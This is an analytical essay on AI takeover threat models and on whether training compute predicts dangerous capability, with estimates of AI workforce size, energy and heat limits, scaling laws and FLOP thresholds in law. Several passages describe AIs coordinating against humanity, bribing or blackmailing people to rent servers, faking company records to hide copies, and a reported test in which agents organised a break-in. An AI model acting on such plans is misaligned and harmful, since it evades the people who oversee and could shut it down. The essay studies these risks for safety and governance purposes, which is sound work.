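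This is the overhang left at the end of a training run, and its size depends on how much more compute it takes to train a model than to run it. The 5 × 10^26 FLOP used to train Grok 4 would run only about 160,000 copies for a year. Developers would need 2,000 times as much compute to reach Karnofsky's figure, and they would have it in about 2030 if training runs kept growing fivefold a year. If Byrnes is right that a single gaming chip could train a dangerous AI, the compute used to train it would run one copy for less than a year, and the other copies would need other people's chips.

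Working-age adults would still outnumber 300 million AIs by about sixteen to one, so the AIs would have to multiply further or work together much better than people do. Karnofsky's argument relies heavily on his assumption that they would coordinate against humanity. Copies that work for thousands of competing companies would not necessarily act as a single force, and a balance of power might hold among them. He replies that this balance would not protect people if the AIs on every side had goals that differed from ours and were willing to cooperate with each other. OpenAI's agents organised a break-in together during a test in July 2026, which suggests that copies of one model may well cooperate easily, but the test is weak evidence about models from rival companies.

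### Counting the workers that today's chips could run

Karnofsky's copies would run on the hardware of the 2030s. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, estimate how many AI researchers a leading developer could run on the chips it already has, once AI is good enough to do the job. They start with the number of tokens that OpenAI's hardware can generate in a day. A token is a piece of text, about three-quarters of a word on average. They divide this by the number of tokens a model generates on a task that takes a human researcher one day:

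- 10^13 tokens a day ÷ (5 × 10^5 tokens per researcher-day) = 2 × 10^7 researchers

Frontier companies employ thousands of researchers, and this would give one company 20 million. Chan and colleagues estimate a range of 2 million to 200 million, because the number of tokens per researcher-day could be ten times higher or lower than they assume.

The first number in the division is plausible. *Photons = Tokens* (2026), a paper on the physics and economics of AI, cites an estimate of 10^13 to 10^14 tokens a day worldwide, and a figure from Google that comes to about 3 × 10^13 a day for its models alone in mid-2025. Companies count tokens differently, because some include the text a model reads as well as the text it writes.

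The second number is less reliable. Chan and colleagues take it from a benchmark of AI research tasks, on which models wrote an average of 5 × 10^5 tokens in runs of up to eight hours. That average may differ from the amount they would need to write to do a good day's research, and a model that fails at a problem all day still counts as a full worker.

Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* estimates that OpenAI used about 480,000 H100-equivalents to run its models in 2025, generating some 19 trillion tokens a day. It tries two ways of converting tokens into workers, and Chan and colleagues follow its method. The first is based on how fast people think, which is about 380 words a minute, or 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day. The second is based on how many tokens GPT-5 used on software tasks that take a person an hour, typically between 100,000 and a million.

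In *Compute as People*, the blogger Casey Milkweed estimates, without counting tokens, that one H100 can do an hour of expert work in half an hour, on tasks that models can already do. The table applies this rate to Epoch AI's figure of 480,000 chips, running day and night. The last row divides the same hardware's output, about 10^25 FLOP a day, by a brain's 10^15 FLOP/s.

| How the estimate converts compute into workers | AI workers at one company |
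|---|---|
| Chan and colleagues, tokens written on research tasks | 20 million (2 to 200 million) |
| Epoch AI, speed of human thought | 80 million |
| Epoch AI, tokens written on software tasks | 2.4 to 24 million |
| Epoch AI, both combined | 7 million (400,000 to 300 million) |
| Milkweed's rule | 3 million |
| Processing of a human brain | 100,000 |

The brain-based figure is low because it assumes an AI always needs as much processing as a brain, while current models do many office tasks with far less. The other estimates are all in the millions, though they share several assumptions and most rely on the same guesses about OpenAI's chips. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) puts the number of digital minds active at once worldwide in 2030 at between 60,000 and 400 million. It assumes people would devote only 0.01% or 0.1% of the world's compute to them, and most of the remaining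 variation depends on whether a mind needs as much compute as a small language model or a human brain.

### Whether the workers would be cheap, and good enough

Chan and colleagues assume that an expert-level AI would cost about as much to run as today's models. The first one may cost much more, since developers often get their best results by using extra inference compute. If a day's work took 100 times as much compute, the same chips could run only 200,000 workers instead of twenty million. But Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* reports that the cost of a given level of performance on tests of mathematics, science and games has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. At that rate, a hundredfold saving takes less than two years. The supply of chips is also growing, and Epoch AI finds that compute spending is rising fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. High running costs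 would therefore delay the larger workforce by perhaps a year or two, as long as both trends continued.

Twenty million workers can also only all contribute if there is enough useful work to do at once. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell, 2026), the economist Phil Trammell gives the example of engineers trying to raise a robot factory's productivity. However many engineers join the team, they will not double productivity in ten minutes, because they have to find, make and test improvements, and later improvements build on earlier ones. Copies of one model also tend to make the same mistakes. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr. But copies can read one another's notes without years of training, so he thinks the number that can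 usefully work together could jump when AIs take over from people.

A formula from computer engineering, Amdahl's law, shows how much the slow parts of a job matter. Duraisamy (2025), in *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality*, applies it to science. If a fraction f of the work can go S times faster, the whole job speeds up by

1 ÷ (1 − f + f/S)

Speeding up 40% of a job by a factor of 90 makes the whole job only about 65% faster. Suppose an AI wants to develop a new weapon, and 90% of the programme is thinking while 10% is laboratory work that can't be sped up. Even with unlimited workers, a ten-year programme would take at least a year. That would still be alarming, but 200 million workers would be hardly any faster than 20 million.

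Some harmful work is much easier to divide up because each worker hardly needs the others. Examples include searching software for security holes, deceiving individual people and steering drones. A huge number of AIs would therefore help more with sabotage and manipulation than with inventing a decisive weapon. Economists have also tried to model how much that many AIs would speed up AI research itself.

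The usefulness of extra copies also depends on how capable each one is. Chan and colleagues concede that even a vast number of mediocre researchers may not be able to replace one genius. Their twenty million are equivalent to top researchers only if AI reaches that level, and Epoch AI's seven million covers only the tasks that models can already do. Adding copies does not help if none can manage an essential step. If each copy has a one-in-a-thousand chance of managing it, ten thousand independent attempts will almost certainly produce a success, but somebody has to recognise it. This is easy when the task is to break into a server but much harder when it is to plan the overthrow of a government, because the flaws in most bad plans become apparent only when someone tries them.

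### Switching them off

Karnofsky doubts that cutting the power would stop a hostile population of AIs, though he admits that it would make things harder for them. The AIs would need what he calls a headquarters, a place with servers that people could not easily shut down. They might bribe, blackmail or persuade people to rent servers for them. They might break into a company's systems and fake its records so that the AI copies appeared to be doing their normal jobs. Or they might make a deal with a government that wanted their help.

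He thinks running fewer AIs as a precaution would not remove the problem, because it would leave what he calls, borrowing from the researcher Carl Shulman, "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks". If people limited human-level AI to a small share of the world's chips, a single escaped copy would find plenty of unused computing power to rent and little competition for it.

The workforce estimates indicate how large a headquarters the AIs would need. Epoch AI's central figures imply about 15 workers for each H100-equivalent. A thousand such chips would draw roughly a megawatt and could run 15,000 workers, and nobody would notice one more server hall of that size. Karnofsky's 300 million workers would need about 20 million H100-equivalents and 20 gigawatts, more than twenty times the power of Colossus 2. On current hardware, the AIs could hide a small workforce but not one that rivals the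 human population. This might change quickly. If the fall in costs carried over to this kind of work, the power needed would drop from 20 gigawatts to about 120 megawatts in two years, as much as an ordinary large data centre uses.

### Why almost any goal calls for more hardware

Karnofsky explains how AIs could win but not why they would want to fight. An older argument about resources supplies a motive. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued that a capable AI would tend to acquire resources and protect itself because both help with nearly any purpose. Bostrom developed the idea in *Superintelligence*. His best-known example involving computing power is an AI whose only goal is to prove or disprove the Riemann hypothesis, an unsolved problem in mathematics. Without any hostility toward people, it turns the Earth and everything on it into computing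 hardware because more computing power gives it a better chance of success.

Bostrom uses the term "infrastructure profusion" for cases where an AI converts most of the available resources into equipment for its goal, and people die because they depended on those resources. *Superintelligence 12*, a guide for readers of his book, explains why he thinks even a modest goal could lead to this. Suppose an AI wants to make exactly ten paperclips. Once it has made ten, it is almost certain that it has succeeded, but it might have miscounted or its sensors might be faulty. If nothing else matters to the AI, raising its confidence from 99.9999% to 99.99999% is worth any amount of extra checking. It gains nothing by stopping, so it builds more sensors and computers to keep checking.

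Bostrom's argument is about an AI that already has a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough power to overcome everyone else, as John Danaher explains in a commentary for IEET, a think tank on the ethics of technology. Infrastructure profusion explains why people would die after such an AI had won, but the AI would first have to win, by numbers or in some other way. Building infrastructure may itself be part of winning, though. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* points out that many of the ways an AI could take over involve its control of new physical infrastructure.

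Yudkowsky and Soares hold this view in its strongest form. Soares said on the podcast Clearer Thinking that if AIs do not care about us and use the world's resources for their own ends, "we tend to die as a side effect". In a supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the two describe an AI boiling off the oceans to cool its computers, and machines around the Sun collecting most of the light the Earth now receives.

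### Land, energy and heat

Nearly all the electricity that a chip uses ends up as heat. Cooling equipment moves the heat out of the building, but the planet as a whole can lose it only by radiating it into space, and to radiate more, the Earth has to get warmer. A simple calculation shows how much computing it would take for this to matter:

- Data centres used about 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, an average of 55 gigawatts, or 5.5 × 10^10 watts
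- The Earth absorbs about 1.2 × 10^17 watts of sunlight, and 1% of that is 1.2 × 10^15 watts
- 1.2 × 10^15 ÷ (5.5 × 10^10) = about 22,000, which is a little over 14 doublings

If data centres' energy use doubled every year, they would produce that much heat in about 14 years. Their use grew by only about 17% between 2024 and 2025, and at that rate it would take over 60 years. Early signs suggest slightly faster growth in 2026. *TokWatt* (2026), a database of AI energy use, calculates that a billion people making typical daily use of AI would need 64 terawatt-hours a year, and puts this at 11% of all data-centre consumption in 2026. That implies a total of about 580 terawatt-hours, 20% more than in 2025. These totals include ordinary computing. Judging by OpenAI's capacity, AI's own use is growing faster.

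The figures below illustrate exponential growth. They are not a forecast, because nothing suggests that either rate would hold for so long. The warming figures include only the effect of the extra heat.

| Heat from data centres | Watts | Years at one doubling a year | Years at 17% a year | Warming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All the energy people use today | 1.9 × 10^13 | 8 | 37 | 0.01°C |
| 1% of the sunlight the Earth absorbs | 1.2 × 10^15 | 14 | 64 | 0.6°C |
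| 1,000 times all the energy people use today | 1.9 × 10^16 | 18 | 81 | 10°C |
| As much as all the sunlight the Earth absorbs | 1.2 × 10^17 | 21 | 93 | 48°C |

Heat equal to 1% of absorbed sunlight would be a serious problem, but people would survive it. Extra water vapour and other feedbacks might bring the warming to around 2°C. Four doublings later, the heat would devastate most life on the planet. If growth were that fast, people would have about four years between the first clear warming and a disaster.

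The calculation applies to power from nuclear reactors, fuels or satellites, which adds heat that would not otherwise have reached the surface. Solar panels on the ground mostly use sunlight that would have warmed the Earth anyway, but they take up land. In average sunshine, a 20% efficient panel produces about 40 watts per square metre, averaged over day and night. Today's data centres could run on 1,400 square kilometres of panels, but 1.2 × 10^15 watts would require 30 million square kilometres, an area the size of Africa. An AI whose power use grew to that level would use up either the farmland or the planet's capacity to lose heat.

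In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, Yudkowsky argues that we would not be safe just because we need very little of the solar system's resources. The Earth receives about 4.5 × 10^-10 of the Sun's light, so a civilisation that captured all of that light would give up less than a billionth of it by leaving us our share. Yudkowsky compares this to Bernard Arnault's $170 billion, of which the same fraction is $77, and Arnault does not send $77 to everyone who would like it. Eight billion people need about 800 gigawatts of food energy to stay alive, and Yudkowsky and Soares think an AI would use that power on us only if it preferred our survival to everything else it could do with it.

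Those 800 gigawatts are about 15 times what all data centres used in 2025, and growing people's food takes far more energy than that, in the form of sunlight. Supporting people would take a trivial share of an AI's resources only after it had expanded enormously. During the expansion, while it was still short of power, it would compete with people for a large part of what it wanted.

Other people who take AI takeover seriously doubt that an AI would heat the Earth on purpose. It could move into space instead, and boiling the oceans might save it a few years at most and perhaps only days. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that any delay puts more galaxies out of reach because the universe is expanding, but this matters only to an AI that cares about distant galaxies.

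### Goals that can be satisfied

Many goals give an AI little reason to expand. *Superintelligence 12* mentions goals that take few resources to fulfil, goals with a short time limit and preferences that avoid risk, which all make large investments in infrastructure less attractive. It also quotes the psychologist Steven Pinker, who thinks the scenario projects the psychology of dominant males onto machines. "Being smart is not the same as wanting something", he writes. In the discussion, one reader noted that people usually settle for an option that is good enough rather than look for the best one, and another proposed telling the AI to make ten paperclips without disturbing anything else. An AI that can understand the request for ten paperclips can also understand the request not to disturb anything else.

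Pinker is right that intelligence does not determine goals, but Omohundro's argument assumes only that an AI has a goal and recognizes that resources would help achieve it, not that it wants to dominate. The ten paperclips argument is weaker than it looks, because it assumes an AI that would sacrifice everything else for any tiny increase in certainty. Whether training produces such AIs is an empirical question, though current language models usually stop when they have finished a task. Pessimists such as Yudkowsky and Soares reply that developers do not choose an AI's goals by writing instructions, so developers cannot count on an AI to keep to a sensible limit once it is powerful enough to ignore them. They would add that with many AIs in the world, one with open-ended goals may be enough to cause a catastrophe. But that AI would have to outgrow all the others, and AIs with modest goals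 would have good reason to stop it.

An AI might care about people a little. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* suggests that models trained on human writing might feel about us as we might feel about a civilisation of intelligent octopuses, which we would not let die out if we could save it easily and safely. Humanity would then survive without being in charge. Critics say that getting an AI to care even slightly, in a way that lasts, is almost as hard as getting it to share our values completely. They also say that keeping humans around would be risky for the AI, because people might build a rival AI. Neither side has much evidence, since nobody has seen how a superhuman AI treats people it no longer needs.

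### Who would run the factories

An AI using 1.2 × 10^15 watts of computing would need over a trillion chips at 1,000 watts each, about 60,000 times as many as designers had shipped by late 2025. People make those chips, mine the materials, run the power stations and repair the machines. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra, who now works at the AI evaluation group METR, and Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who covers AI and robotics, debate when AI could do without people. Cotra calls an AI self-sufficient if its population could keep growing after every human had died, and thinks AI will more likely than not reach that point within ten years. Lee gives it less than a 10% chance within twenty years, with a median of fifty years, and thinks it may never happen.

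Cotra's main reason is that robots have worse brains than bodies. Manufacturers already make thousands of humanoid robots a year, and she expects better AI to make them useful. Lee doubts that the bodies are good enough. Human hands have a delicate touch and can heal, while a robot whose elbow motor wears out after a week is no use to a factory. He also recalls reporting on a company whose delivery robots seemed ready to spread everywhere. Six years later the company had grown, but the robots were still uncommon. Inference Magazine's *And then we get the robots* agrees with Lee on hardware, arguing that even a superintelligence with perfect simulations could not get today's robots to do everything people can.

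Lee's other argument concerns knowledge that nobody has written down. If everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished and left the machines and textbooks behind, he thinks the rest of humanity might take decades to restart the factories. Thousands of workers in Taiwan know which settings a particular machine needs. Cotra replies that companies will train AIs on this work because it is so profitable, and that a sufficiently intelligent AI could relearn it by trial and error. An AI could also choose a simpler supply chain than the existing one, which people designed to be cheap at an enormous scale.

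Cotra and Lee agree that an AI might come to rely on people for physical work long before it could do without them. Workers with cameras and earpieces could follow its instructions without knowing much. Cotra thinks a few thousand workers might be enough alongside millions of robots. Lee thinks it would take many more, perhaps tens of millions, because the awkward jobs are spread all over the world. For example, if the AI needs ore from a mine in Chile, somebody has to be at that mine.

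If Lee is right, people would keep a veto over physical expansion for decades, provided they noticed in time and agreed to use it. Noticing should not be hard, since outsiders can already track large data centres by satellite, and data centres would use as much energy as humanity does today after only eight of the fourteen doublings. Forethought also expects industrial growth to start later than any intelligence explosion and to be slower at first, so for a time AIs would be very capable but still depend on human industry.

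The main difficulty may be agreeing to stop. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster of AI progress, told Luisa Rodriguez in an interview that the first country or company to build a robot economy would gain huge economic and military advantages. He described people building the infrastructure willingly, perhaps with superintelligent AIs coaching unskilled construction workers over the phone, and the AIs having no need to hide it. Karnofsky makes the related point that governments usually see some sign of a revolution coming, but that people can go from peace to open revolt very quickly once they think they can win.

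### Harm that needs few chips

AI might not need to run in large numbers or on vast amounts of hardware to kill a great many people. Chan and colleagues give the example of disease. AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture a vaccine and deliver it to each patient. A small number of capable AIs, or one AI helping a human attacker, could exploit that difference. Computer attacks favour the attacker less, because defenders can use AI at the same speed, although organisations are often slow to install fixes.

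Even in the story at the centre of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, people die from a pathogen rather than from heat or loss of land. According to SuperSummary's study guide, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the pathogen causes cancer. People are so desperate for help that they devote every GPU in the world to an AI that designs a separate cure for each patient, which gives the AI control of the chips. A tenth of the population dies within six months, and factories start making humanoid robots to replace the missing workers.

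Cotra's idea of self-sufficiency gives one reason why an AI might want this order of events. If it killed everyone before it could run power stations and chip factories without them, its hardware would soon fail. An AI that wanted to survive would have to wait, or leave enough people alive to do the work. That risk would not deter an AI that did not care about its own survival, or a person who used an AI to make a weapon.

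## Whether training compute predicts dangerous capability

If a few copies of one model could help somebody release a pathogen, governments would want to know which models have that ability, ideally before developers finish training them. Training compute is an obvious thing to check because developers know it in advance and it closely tracks how well a model predicts text. It tracks any particular skill, dangerous or not, much less closely.

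### How error falls as compute rises

A language model learns by predicting the next token in a text. Its error, or loss, is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next, averaged over a large sample of text. The loss is near zero when the model gives the correct tokens probabilities near one. A scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts the loss from the model's size, amount of training data and training compute.

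In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) trained models ranging from 768 to 1.5 billion parameters. The loss followed a power law, falling by the same percentage with every tenfold increase in compute, about 11% in their fit. When they changed the ratio of the network's width to its depth by a factor of 40 but kept its size fixed, the loss changed by only a few per cent. This is some of the best experimental evidence for the capability claim. But nearly all their models were transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, so they were mostly comparing variations on one algorithm.

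Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, fitted a more detailed formula to more than 400 models:

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

- L is the loss.
- N is the number of parameters in the model.
- D is the number of tokens in its training data.
- E is the floor, the loss that would remain even for a perfect predictor, because nobody can fully predict what a person will write next. Their estimate is 1.69.
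- A/N^a is the extra loss from the model's limited size, with A = 406.4 and a = 0.34.
- B/D^b is the extra loss from its limited training, with B = 410.7 and b = 0.28.

A second formula, C = 6ND, approximates training compute C, in FLOP, from the number of parameters N and training tokens D. Kaplan and colleagues get the 6 by counting operations per parameter for each token. Making a prediction takes one multiplication and one addition, and working out how to adjust the parameter takes about four more operations. Hoffmann and colleagues compared the formula with a full count of operations for six models and found that the two agreed to within 10%.

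They tested their results by building Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters that learned from 1.4 trillion tokens. The formulas show what ten times as much compute would have bought, if the developers had split the increase evenly between size and data:

- Chinchilla's training compute: 6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.4 × 10^12) = about 5.9 × 10^23 FLOP
- Its error above the floor: 0.0835 + 0.1632 = 0.2467
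- Ten times the compute: N and D each grow by the square root of 10, or about 3.16
- New error above the floor: 0.0564 + 0.1182 = 0.1746

The error above the floor falls by 29%, and halving it would take about a hundred times the compute. Because the floor stays the same, the total loss falls only from 1.94 to 1.86, which corresponds to a rise from 14.4% to 15.5% in the probability the model typically gives the right token.

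The formula's constants are uncertain. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered 240 of the original data points from the colours in a published chart, fitted the formula again and found that the 2022 fit was poor. One of the 2022 paper's lead authors confirmed that a setting had made the fitting program stop too early. The new estimates put the floor at 1.82 and both exponents near 0.36, so a tenfold increase in compute cuts the error above the floor by 34%. They also imply that developers should use about 20 tokens for each parameter, which matches what Chinchilla itself used, whereas the old constants implied about 70.

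*Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) shows mathematically that when the formula's two exponents are nearly equal, the best ratio of tokens to parameters stays almost the same at every scale. The formula therefore works well for dividing a compute budget between parameters and tokens, but less well for predicting the loss of much larger models. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) fitted it to small training runs and found that its predictions got worse as the gap in compute between those runs and the target model grew.

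Even the loss depends partly on how compute is split between parameters and data. Gopher, an earlier model from the same company, used about as much compute as Chinchilla but had four times the parameters and about a fifth of the data. By the 2022 formula, Gopher would have needed roughly four times the compute to match Chinchilla's loss. Chinchilla also scored 67.5% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, which was more than seven points above Gopher, although a regulator who looked only at FLOP would have rated the two models about equal.

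### Why a smooth curve can hide a sudden skill

The loss is an average over every kind of text, and a dangerous skill may affect very little of it. Suppose that knowing how to make a certain pathogen matters for one token in a million. If a model learned to predict those tokens perfectly, cutting its loss on them from 5 to 0, its average loss would fall by 0.000005. The tenfold increase in compute above lowers the average by 0.07, about 14,000 times as much, so the new skill would not be noticeable in the loss curve.

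Models also seem to gain individual skills abruptly. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) call an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones do not, so that nobody could have predicted it by extending the trend from small models. They collected dozens of examples, and in most of them models did no better than guessing until they reached a certain scale.

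| Ability | Model | Training compute at which it appeared, FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Adding and subtracting three-digit numbers | GPT-3 (13 billion parameters) | 2.3 × 10^22 |
| Benefiting from step-by-step reasoning on word problems | LaMDA | 1.3 × 10^23 |
| Adding and subtracting four- and five-digit numbers | GPT-3 (175 billion parameters) | 3.1 × 10^23 |
| Answering questions designed to trick models into repeating falsehoods | Gopher | 5.0 × 10^23 |
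| Telling whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences | PaLM | 2.5 × 10^24 |

The last row supports compute as a predictor. GPT-3 did no better than chance on this test, and its developers suggested that the model's design or training objective might be at fault. PaLM later succeeded with the same basic design and about eight times the compute. The arithmetic results are evidence against compute as a predictor, because LaMDA needed about 10^23 FLOP to do sums that GPT-3 managed with 2 × 10^22. The compute at which a skill appears can therefore differ fivefold between two similar models. Wei and colleagues warn that this threshold is not a fixed property of the skill, and that better data may lower it.

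Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argue that the jumps come from how researchers keep score. A sum with a five-digit answer is right only if all five digits are right. If a model gets each digit right with probability p, and the digits are independent, it gets the whole answer right with probability p^5. A steady improvement in p then looks like a leap in the score. The effect is stronger for longer tasks:

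| Chance of getting each step right | All of 5 steps right | All of 50 steps right |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 33% | 0.001% |
| 90% | 59% | 0.5% |
| 95% | 77% | 8% |
| 99% | 95% | 61% |
| 99.9% | 99.5% | 95% |

"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tested whether apparent leaps in ability result from how answers are scored. On arithmetic problems, GPT-3 models improved smoothly with size when scored by the number of wrong digits instead of wrong answers. Asking many more questions showed that even the small models got a few sums right, which shorter tests had missed. In BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two scoring rules, neither of which gives credit for a close answer.

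Schaeffer and colleagues' argument is more useful for forecasting danger than for ruling it out. Someone who wants to make a weapon with a model's help gains little from instructions that are 90% correct, so the all-or-nothing score may be the one that matters. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, a law journal article, makes a similar point that people care about how often a self-driving car crashes, not how close it came to driving well. If Schaeffer and colleagues are right, evaluators could still predict a fifty-step skill by measuring each step separately. They would have to know the steps and test the model on them, because its FLOP count would not show how well it performs each one.

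Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, found jumps in performance that persist when the scoring method changes. They trained more than 30 models on the same mixture of English and Chinese text and gave them twelve tests. On eight of the tests, scores rose steadily as the loss fell. On the other four, two exams and two sets of mathematical word problems, models of every size performed at chance until their loss fell to about 2.2, then improved. The two exams showed the same pattern when the researchers used a continuous measure, the probability that the model gave to the correct answer. They suspect that the four tests are harder, since a reading test with much the same format as the exams showed no such delay.

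The researchers also trained 28 smaller models on up to 500 billion tokens each, and all of them stayed close to chance on the four hard tests. A developer who had seen only those models would have had no sign of the improvement to come. But models of different sizes began to improve at the same loss, so once somebody has found that threshold, others can predict when their own models will reach it. That works only if they use the same data, the same way of dividing text into tokens and the same kind of network, and developers change all three between generations.

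Other attempts to predict test scores from loss have had mixed results. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, reanalysed existing data and found that, after a suitable transformation, scores closely followed a linear trend in only 39% of cases. Seemingly harmless changes to an experiment could alter the trend completely. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) offers a partial explanation for multiple-choice tests. A model's score depends on the probability it gives the right answer compared with the few wrong answers offered. More training reliably raises the probability of the right answer, but it may also raise that of a wrong one.

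Some researchers think better methods will make sudden gains in capability predictable. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, reports predicting when a skill would appear during individual training runs by watching for an internal change that comes first. To check for false alarms, he built 33 models that could not acquire the skill. He worked with small language models and toy problems, and he concedes that the published checkpoints of larger models cannot test whether the method works run by run. The method also requires access to the model during training, whereas training compute is attractive as a predictor because it is known beforehand. Bengio and colleagues conclude that experts still disagree about how unpredictable sudden gains are. They also describe models becoming much better at adding large numbers, without extra training, when people prompted them to work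 step by step.

None of this research measured dangerous skills directly. The tests were mostly school exams, arithmetic and puzzles, and nobody knows whether the ability to plan a cyberattack would improve steadily, as reading comprehension did, or follow the pattern of the harder exams. A safety plan should allow for both. Even if loss falls smoothly, a dangerous skill may appear without warning, and larger models may succeed at tasks on which small models show no improvement.

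### Better models from less training

*Accuracy increases with estimated training compute* (Denain, 2025) finds that, across recent models, those trained on more compute still tend to do better on hard benchmarks. But the comparison leaves out many of the best performers, including OpenAI's o1, because nobody outside the companies has a good estimate of their compute. The missing models are the most likely to break the pattern, since o1 was among the first "reasoning" models, which are trained with reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before answering.

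GPT-4.5 shows that a model can improve as much as its training compute predicts and still disappoint. In *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting*, the blogger tmychow used eight Llama 3 models, from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, to estimate how much benchmark scores improve with compute. Meta released all eight within eight months, so its methods had little time to change. Assuming that GPT-4.5 took ten times GPT-4's training compute, tmychow found that it scored about as well as this trend predicted, or better. Yet Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, told Transformer he believes OpenAI considered it worse at coding than a smaller model from Anthropic. If so, Anthropic had found a way to improve coding performance without training as large a model.

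Earlier GPT models each used roughly a hundred times more training compute than the one before. GPT-5 would have needed about 10^27 FLOP to continue the pattern, but it probably used less than GPT-4.5. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) attributes this to OpenAI's decision to focus on post-training, the stage after a model has learned to predict text, and to do it on a smaller model. Epoch AI expected training compute to rise again once developers had scaled up post-training too.

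The gains from this approach are large. Epoch AI, which combines many benchmarks into a single capabilities index, finds that the highest score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without this training. These figures show that the size of the run in which a model learns from text has become a worse guide to what the model can do. They do not show that chips have become less important, because reinforcement learning and long answers also use compute.

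Longer inference is a particular problem for anyone who relies on training compute, because a user can add it after the developer has finished training. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) reports that some newer systems have kept improving on a puzzle benchmark as inference compute rose by a factor of 10,000. A model below a legal threshold might therefore perform as well as one above it. However, a model of GPT-4's generation could probably gain little from 100,000 times the usual inference compute without further research on how to use it. Longer inference also reduces how many copies can run at once. If each copy uses 10,000 times as much compute, hardware that could run seven million ordinary AI workers could run only 700. That would be too few to defeat humanity by numbers, but it would still be a large group of virology experts.

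Distillation further weakens the link between compute and capability. Developers train a small model on the outputs of a large one, so the small model benefits from compute that its own FLOP count may leave out. Distillation and steadily improving algorithms are among the reasons open models catch up quickly. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* concludes that any ability of the best models will probably be widely available within a year, in models that can run on a personal computer. A forum post, *How to update if pre training is dead*, estimates that the Chinese models DeepSeek-R1-0528 and Kimi K2 each took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train on text, between 1/200 and 1/100 of its estimate for GPT-4.5. The formula C = 6ND, where N is the number of parameters used for each token and D is the number of training tokens, gives nearly the same answer for the DeepSeek model.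 It uses 37 billion parameters for each token and was trained on about 15 trillion tokens, so the result is 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

Specialised models, such as AlphaFold 2, can be smaller still. Evo 2, the Arc Institute's DNA model, has 40 billion parameters and was trained on 9.3 trillion letters of DNA, which works out to about 2 × 10^24 FLOP using C = 6ND. To make it harder to misuse, its developers excluded the genomes of viruses that infect humans, animals and plants from the training data. That choice probably affects the danger more than a tenfold increase in compute would. A model like this cannot coach a beginner through laboratory work as a chatbot can, but it could be more dangerous than a chatbot if a trained biologist used it.

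### Laws that count FLOP

Several governments have nevertheless written training compute thresholds into law, and these laws are a practical test of how well compute identifies risky models. The thresholds determine which developers have to evaluate their models, publish safety plans or report incidents, but they do not limit how much compute anyone may use.

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP, and the European Commission can add models below that threshold. President Biden's 2023 executive order set the first US threshold, at 10^26 operations for most models and 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill with a compute threshold, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it and questioned whether the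 amount of computation was the right test. In 2025 Newsom signed SB 53, which applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations and places its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. New York's RAISE Act also uses 10^26.

These laws do not all count the same compute. Most published estimates cover the final run on text but not later stages. The EU Act also counts fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data, as *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* explains, and California's law includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The table applies the thresholds to published estimates and the two calculations above, so a model's legal total could be higher. Estimates for GPT-4.5 differ almost tenfold. Epoch AI estimates 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP, tmychow's assumption of a tenfold increase over GPT-4 implies about 2 × 10^26, and the comparison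 in *How to update if pre training is dead* implies 3 to 6 × 10^26.

| Model | Estimated training compute, FLOP | Above 10^25 (EU) | Above 10^26 (California, New York) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold 2 | Under 10^23 | No | No |
| Evo 2 | 2 × 10^24 | No | No |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 3 × 10^24 | No | No |
| GPT-4.5 | 6.4 × 10^25 to 6 × 10^26 | Yes | Uncertain |
| GPT-5 | Probably less than GPT-4.5 | Probably | Uncertain |
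| Claude Opus 4 | 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26 | Yes | Uncertain |
| Grok 4 | 5 × 10^26 | Yes | Yes |

The American threshold may be a poor predictor of dangerous capability. It covers Grok 4 but could miss GPT-5, although assessors did not find Grok 4 markedly better. Outsiders cannot tell whether GPT-4.5 exceeds it. The European threshold of 10^25 FLOP works well for large general models but misses DeepSeek-R1-0528, a capable reasoning model that anyone can download. That model would have reached the threshold only if its later training had used more than twice as much compute as its initial training on text.

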